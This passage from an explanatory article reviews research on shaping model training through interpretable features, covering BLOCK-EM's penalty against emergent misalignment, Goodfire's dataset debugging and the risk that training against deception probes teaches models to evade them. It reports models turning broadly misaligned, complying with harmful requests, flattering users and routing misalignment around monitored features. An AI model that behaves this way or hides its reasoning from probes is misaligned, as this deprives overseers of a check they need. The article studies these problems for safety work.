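| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then more training on the original biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues produced a classifier that performed nearly as well as one trained on labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors, without using any such biographies. People supplied the missing information that gender was not supposed to matter. Further training on the biased biographies did not restore the classifier's dependence on gender, although in principle it could have learned to use gender in another way.

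The method needed features that people could understand. The researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons they looked at instead. Even when they used the balanced biographies to choose 55 neurons to switch off, the classifier got only 75.5% of professions right. The test was also favourable, with a small model, two professions and an unwanted clue that most readers would recognise. Reading 67 features is practical, but a general-purpose model would have far more.

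### Blocking a lesson during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated questions. They worked mainly with an eight-billion-parameter model and data that taught it to give bad financial advice. Before they could block anything, they had to find the features responsible:

1. They let one copy of the model become broadly misaligned, then used 44 prompts to find the features whose activity had changed most from the original.
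2. They strengthened or weakened each candidate feature, and kept those that could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned copy behave better.
3. They ranked these features by how much they could change behaviour without making too many answers incoherent, and selected 20.

They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. Leaving out the average over tokens, the penalty for features that misalignment strengthens is

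$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless a feature that misalignment strengthens becomes more active than in the original model. Features that misalignment weakens are penalised only if they become less active. All other features can change freely, so the model can still learn its task.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of general questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the same 20 features while training on data from six fields. At an intermediate setting, misalignment was 93% lower on average than in training without the penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by a relative 4.14%. Features found with financial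 advice therefore helped reduce misalignment from training on other subjects, and they worked better than randomly chosen features.

These figures come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misaligned answers gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The penalty applied to one layer in the middle of the network, so they tested whether later layers were bypassing it, but misalignment still returned when they froze those layers. Replacing the middle layer's activity with the original model's removed the misalignment, which suggests that it was already present in that layer. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could also control misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. This resembles the toy model, where training could still raise *b* when *a* was blocked.

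In their comparisons, blocking gave a better balance than preventive steering, inoculation or a penalty on all drift from the original model. They didn't compare it with mixing in carefully chosen ordinary conversations, which gave the best overall results of the safeguards Kaczér and colleagues tested. In that study, steering with an "evil" direction reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, slightly more than the chosen conversations did, but it kept the model from learning much of its assigned task. With steering, only 3.9% of its answers to legal questions contained the bad advice it was supposed to learn, compared with 22.7% without a safeguard.

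Steering did even worse in a small reinforcement-learning test. Without steering, training raised a model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't necessarily give better control than choosing its data well.

### Reading a dataset before training

Blocking a behaviour requires knowing which one to prevent. In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* announced a method for finding unwanted lessons before training. The company is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to people who train models.

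The main test used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo models. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Bhalla and colleagues ran the answers through a model before this training and recorded which features were active. They then looked for groups of features that appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Suppose features for web links appear in 60% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones on sensitive topics, but equally often in both on other topics. One would then expect training to add links to answers on sensitive topics.

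Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed after training (R² = 0.9). For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%. Many of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

For both figures, the researchers measured the changes with the same sort of features they had used to make the predictions, and on prompts from the same dataset. A high score therefore shows that they could predict in-distribution changes, but not that they could predict how the model would behave on unfamiliar prompts.

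They also found problems that other tests could confirm. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. After training, models complied with more harmful requests on standard safety tests. Training on the dataset also led a model to invent web links on sensitive topics and to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions. One group of examples consisted of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) points out that few researchers would have thought to test for that.

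Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to look for unexpected generalisation using less compute. They average a model's internal representations of the candidate data and add the result to the model's activations as it runs. This may reveal some of the biases the model would learn from the data, without any training.

Finding a problem was easier than fixing it. As a test with a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the data to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests, and four fixes greatly reduced this. Reward shaping worked best against the loss of safeguards, fairly consistently leading models to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

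The results were weaker for four behaviours that depended on particular prompts. The best fix reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Removing matching examples of the unwanted fan fiction did not fully stop the model from becoming more likely to write it. The researchers found many more such stories in data from an earlier stage of training, and suggest that rewarding other fan fiction also reinforced this kind.

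### Does training on a signal spoil it?

Suppose a probe detects when a model is about to deceive someone, and developers train the model to keep the probe's score low. Training can lower the score by making the model more honest, or by changing how it represents deception so that the probe misses it. Critics of intentional design argue that training will push unwanted behaviour into whatever parts of the model the tools can't read. Developers would then lose an independent check that they may need most when they can't judge the model's answers.

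Some evidence supports this worry. The blocking experiment controlled 20 features, but misalignment returned through others, so a developer who monitored only those 20 could have missed it. Bhalla and colleagues saw a related effect when they used steering during training to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Adding the refusal direction to the model's activity had less effect after training than before. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker, though the loss was smaller. Steering on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones preserved the direction better.

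Goodfire agrees that the simplest versions of training against a probe fail, but argues that better designs can avoid the problem. Its main evidence comes from work on false statements by language models. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro graded a model's attempts to retract or correct its errors. Probes learned to reproduce those grades from internal features, using less compute than Gemini, and the probes' scores became the reward.

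The important precaution was to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training could change the text the copy read but not how the copy represented it. Goodfire reports that the precaution continued to work over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect false statements when applied to the trained model itself.

That result is a counterexample to the claim that training on a probe must ruin it. But it comes from a company that sells the approach, and it concerns false statements, which a grader can often check against outside facts. A frozen copy also doesn't prevent a model from learning to write text that fools the probe. This is most worrying for hidden aims, where there may be no reliable grader to detect it.

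McGrath also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping different ones for testing, much as engineers hold back test data. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer could examine the model slowly and thoroughly before release. The tools may not be independent enough, though. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful ones share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one might defeat the others. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

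### Where does pirate speech end?

A developer who wants to remove "pirate speech" still has to decide whether the model should be able to write a pirate's lines in a children's story, use "port" and "starboard" in an answer about sailing, or say "aye" to a Scottish user. The label doesn't settle these cases. In practice, the outcome will depend on what the selected feature responds to and how training uses it.

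Bhalla and colleagues tested what such labels cover by trying to reduce formatting habits one at a time, including bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Targeting one habit usually reduced the others too. Some probes meant to detect a single habit seemed to detect decorated text in general. Features from a sparse autoencoder had fewer side effects but also reduced the target habit less, possibly because the autoencoder had split it into several features, such as bold text in different file formats. A label can therefore cover too much or too little. The researchers could measure these effects because a computer can count emojis and tables, but there is no equally simple way to count flattery.

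Choosing the right feature can be hard even when people agree on what the label should cover. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that several features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

Bhalla and colleagues think future methods will need to represent how concepts are related. A developer could then make a model use fewer tables while keeping its other formatting, or stop it from deferring to false claims while keeping it polite. Someone would still have to draw those boundaries. If a language model chose the lessons, as McGrath suggests, the boundaries would depend on how that model interprets its constitution.

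Choosing by label can still be easier than listing cases. The hospital that painted the metal token out of its X-rays still wanted its classifier to notice pacemakers. If the network had separate features for tokens, lettering and medical devices, the hospital could block the first two and keep the third without describing every possible image. If one feature covered all three, blocking it would also hide pacemakers from the classifier. The hospital would need some X-rays of patients with pacemakers to find out which was true.
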